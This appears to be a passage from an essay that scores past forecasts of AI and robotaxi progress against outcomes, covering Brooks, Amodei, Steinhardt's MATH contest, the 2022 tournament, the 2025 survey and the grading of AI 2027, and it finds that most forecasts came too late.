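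Brooks's forecast for the first full taxi service was much too late. He predicted that no driverless service would offer a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one major city, before 2032. He accepts that by the end of 2024 Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". That took seven years and he had allowed at least fourteen, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at most 0.5. Brin's forecast was too early by about the same factor.

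Brooks puts that forecast in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" rather than scoring it as wrong. The category is for achievements that look like what he predicted but fall short of what companies promised. He objects that Waymo relies on agents who talk to passengers, staff who send instructions to the cars, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door left open.

Some readers think he is bending the definitions in his own favour. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user bhelkey accuses him of "heavy handed rules lawyering". bhelkey points out that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another user replies that a disengagement means a full return to manual control, so remote advice does not count, and that companies keep secret how often they give such advice. bhelkey then concedes that a car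 needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be level 4.

Brooks set his condition in advance. By January 2019 he had written that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's remote staff give the car instructions and do not drive it. He has also applied the condition unevenly. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote help towards his fifty-city forecast, which would hold either way, but he kept the strict definition for his 2032 forecast, where relaxing it would have made him wrong.

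The "no earlier than" form also protects a forecaster, because an event that never happens counts as a success. Brooks had predicted special freeway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021. When he realised nobody was working on them, he asked whether he deserved any credit and marked the forecast as too early. His scepticism about Tesla may also have gone too far. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service", but by November it had driverless taxis in eight metropolitan areas.

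### Amodei's forecast for code

AI companies have also set deadlines for AI to do programmers' work. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He did not limit the forecast to his own company.

Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the news site Infobae. That was 18 months after the forecast, which gives a ratio of 3 against the longer limit of six months. But Claude may have passed 90% well before September. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic, which would make the ratio about 1.2. His remark is weaker evidence than the filing because he was defending his own forecast. The ratio for Anthropic's code probably lies between the two figures.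 The ratio for code in general must be higher if other companies adopted AI more slowly.

Amodei's target was also easier to meet than the goal of a driverless car. If AI writes 90% of the code, engineers can write the rest and correct mistakes, much as a driver takes over from a supervised car. Musk made a comparable forecast in 2013, that Teslas would drive 90% of miles themselves within three years, but a car without a driver has to handle the remaining miles too.

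In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found errors of a similar size. Company leaders were the main group whose dates were too early, though only slightly. What they expected in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. He offers this as a rule of thumb, based on a period when AI was improving faster than it had before 2024. By this rule, the full autonomy Musk forecast in October 2015 would have arrived no later than October 2024, more than a year before Tesla's first driverless taxis in Austin.

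## Forecasts of benchmark scores: MATH and its successors

Amodei and Musk were forecasting their own companies' work, but most people who forecast benchmark scores don't build the systems being tested. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score AI systems, so anyone can check exactly how far off a forecast was. A forecast was too pessimistic if it was below the actual score and too optimistic if it was above.

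### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning group at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform where people win money for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 contestants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

Steinhardt's group had built one of the benchmarks, MATH, from competition problems that people solve without a calculator. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth measures how often a program still correctly classifies pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after someone has altered them to fool it.

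| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Contestants also gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result, and the results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside them. The benchmark of altered images was the only one where progress was slower than forecast. That worried Steinhardt because resistance to such alterations is a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure ability.

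The error on MATH looks even larger in months than in percentage points. When the contest opened, the best score was 6.9%, and the contestants expected about 52% by June 2025, some 46 months away. Google's language model Minerva reached nearly that score in about ten months, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was about 0.2. Correcting for the planning fallacy would have made the forecast less accurate. Multiplying the 46 months by 1.6, the thesis students' ratio, would have moved the expected date for 52% from June 2025 to late 2027.

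Steinhardt would have done worse than the contestants. In 2021 he was surprised that they expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached that high. He suspected that typical machine-learning researchers expected even less, though none had registered a forecast that could confirm it. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

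### Excuses for the MATH forecast

The contestants had little financial incentive to forecast carefully. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes spread over four years, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind also limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought this limit might have kept his range from including the MMLU result. On MATH, however, he had not used the full width available, and he thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

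Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Their software put no limit on the ranges. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50%, so they made the same error despite better pay and better software.

Lucky timing mattered more. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the delay would have changed the verdict for only that year, because by June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, compared with the contestants' original forecast of 21%.

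### Percentage points and low scores

A benchmark score that improves at a constant rate does not gain the same number of percentage points each year. In explaining why his own forecasts were too late, Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%.

Suppose a model gives one right answer for every 49 wrong, a score of 2%, and that this ratio of right to wrong answers doubles every six months. Its scores over three years will be 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who saw only the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and expected two more points every six months would forecast a final score of 14% instead of 57%. Near the top of the scale, the same method produces forecasts that are too high, because each doubling adds fewer points than the last.

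The MATH forecasters did not make this mistake. Their forecasts of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% imply that the ratio of right to wrong answers would roughly double every year. The shape of that curve was sensible, but they were far too cautious about the pace of progress. The ratio rose almost fourteenfold in the first year.

Past benchmarks might have been a useful reference class. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. This is a single case that a reader of Steinhardt's results picked out afterwards, but it shows that the outside view does not always make forecasts later.

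### The 2023 round

In July 2022, soon after Minerva's result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. They turned out well. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his range, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

He had listed the ways researchers might raise the MATH score, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated how much each would add. This was an inside view, although the work was other people's. He got most of the sources of improvement right but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data of every kind.

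The Hypermind contestants also did well on MATH that year, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that their median of 72.5% was too low, since he calculated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%. Two benchmarks are too few to prove that his method is better, but knowing what researchers could already do clearly helped him.

### The 2022 tournament

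A larger test began the same summer. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One question was about QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, and the last was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

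| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups forecast dates that were too late, and the superforecasters' were later. Most superforecasters earned the name in an earlier tournament about world events, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and some may not have been following AI closely. In the first stage of this tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts.

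Outsiders also lacked information that AI companies already had. One participant learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did and withdrew from that question, while everyone else was trying to predict a score that already existed.

In the same tournament, forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the superforecasters predicted slower change than the experts, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI.

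Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which was not the case for MATH.

### From the 2025 survey to *AI 2027*

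By 2025 forecasters had seen several years of fast progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader, with 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, made in November and December 2025. Todd, who is on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with events up to October 2026.

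*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast written as a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The story includes many figures that can be checked.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
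| 2025 survey | RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks, end of 2025 | 1.1 (human experts = 1) | 1.13 | Almost none |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too early |
| 2025 survey | OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too late |
| 2025 survey | Cybench, hacking problems, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too late |
| 2025 survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too late |
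| Panel experts | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Too late |
| Panel experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 53% by end of 2025 | Too late |
| Panel superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too late |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too early |

The survey respondents did best on benchmarks. Some expected that companies would train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified and that scores would climb quickly towards the maximum. Many thought companies would be reluctant to publish Cybench scores suggesting that their models were good at hacking. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

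The panel's experts did much worse on LiveCodeBench Pro. They expected 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure almost immediately. The hard set then contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and each was worth almost seven points. The rise on FrontierMath from 40.7% to 94% may come partly from corrections to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

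Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that his own forecasts were usually too late as well. He had expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. That was reasonable, but the faster trend continued.

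Superforecasters may no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

*AI 2027* is the main exception to these late forecasts because it predicted progress too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that by the end of 2025 the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. With data up to July 2026, they raised this to about 75%. Those figures correspond to ratios of actual to predicted time of about 1.5 and 1.3.

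The grade depends on how they combine the results. In the first grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. The two men were also grading their own work, and some entries, such as how much AI speeds up research, were their own estimates. On the other hand, the story was set in the year its writers considered most likely, and their median dates were later. The story therefore moved faster than their central forecast, and grading it makes that forecast look earlier than it was.

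Real progress has since moved closer to the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was running at 70% to 90% of that pace. In October METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had a chance of under 4% in their most aggressive model. If METR is right, the scenario was too slow on AI's contribution to research, the development its forecasters cared about most, even though it was too fast on benchmarks.

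### Forecasts settled before their deadline

Several of the panel's errors are on questions whose deadlines have not yet passed. This creates the reverse of the problem with Armstrong and Sotala's fifteen failed predictions. The experts' forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 has already proved too late, because AI passed that score in 2026. If progress had stopped at 45%, nobody could have called the forecast too early until 2030. Scoring questions before their deadlines can therefore identify only the forecasts that were too late.

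*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is an example of such early scoring. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February a new Claude model reached about 12 hours, though this measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December. If the model had done badly, there would have been no reason to revisit the forecast ten months early.

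Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem, because a low score counts as much as a high one. Steinhardt's first round, the tournament's three benchmark questions and the 2025 survey together include twelve such forecasts. Eight were too late, two were almost exact and two were too early. These forecasts are not independent, since MATH and MMLU each appear twice and better language models raised most of the scores. Still, early scoring cannot explain why most of the errors are in the same direction. The evidence that forecasts tend to be too late is weaker in the 2025 survey, where the errors were smaller and went in both directions.

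### Scores and real-world effects

A high score does not guarantee that a system is useful. As Epoch AI points out, the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A forecaster could therefore underestimate how fast scores will rise and still expect AI to do work outside the test sooner than it does.

Open Philanthropy found some signs of this in Metaculus forecasts it had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but they were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain the difference.

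Those other measures are poor guides to the effects of AI. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT brought AI to the general public.

The 2025 survey had better measures, and its results were mixed. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but only about 0.6% did. They greatly underestimated the companies' revenue, which reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

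They also underestimated one kind of danger. OpenAI used to rate its models' risks on a scale from low to critical, and the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high in 2025. By the survey's criteria, it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, which seems to have been right. But they were wrong to expect that models would not give non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons.

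Todd reports that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, a little below the actual figure of 5.7%. But most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.
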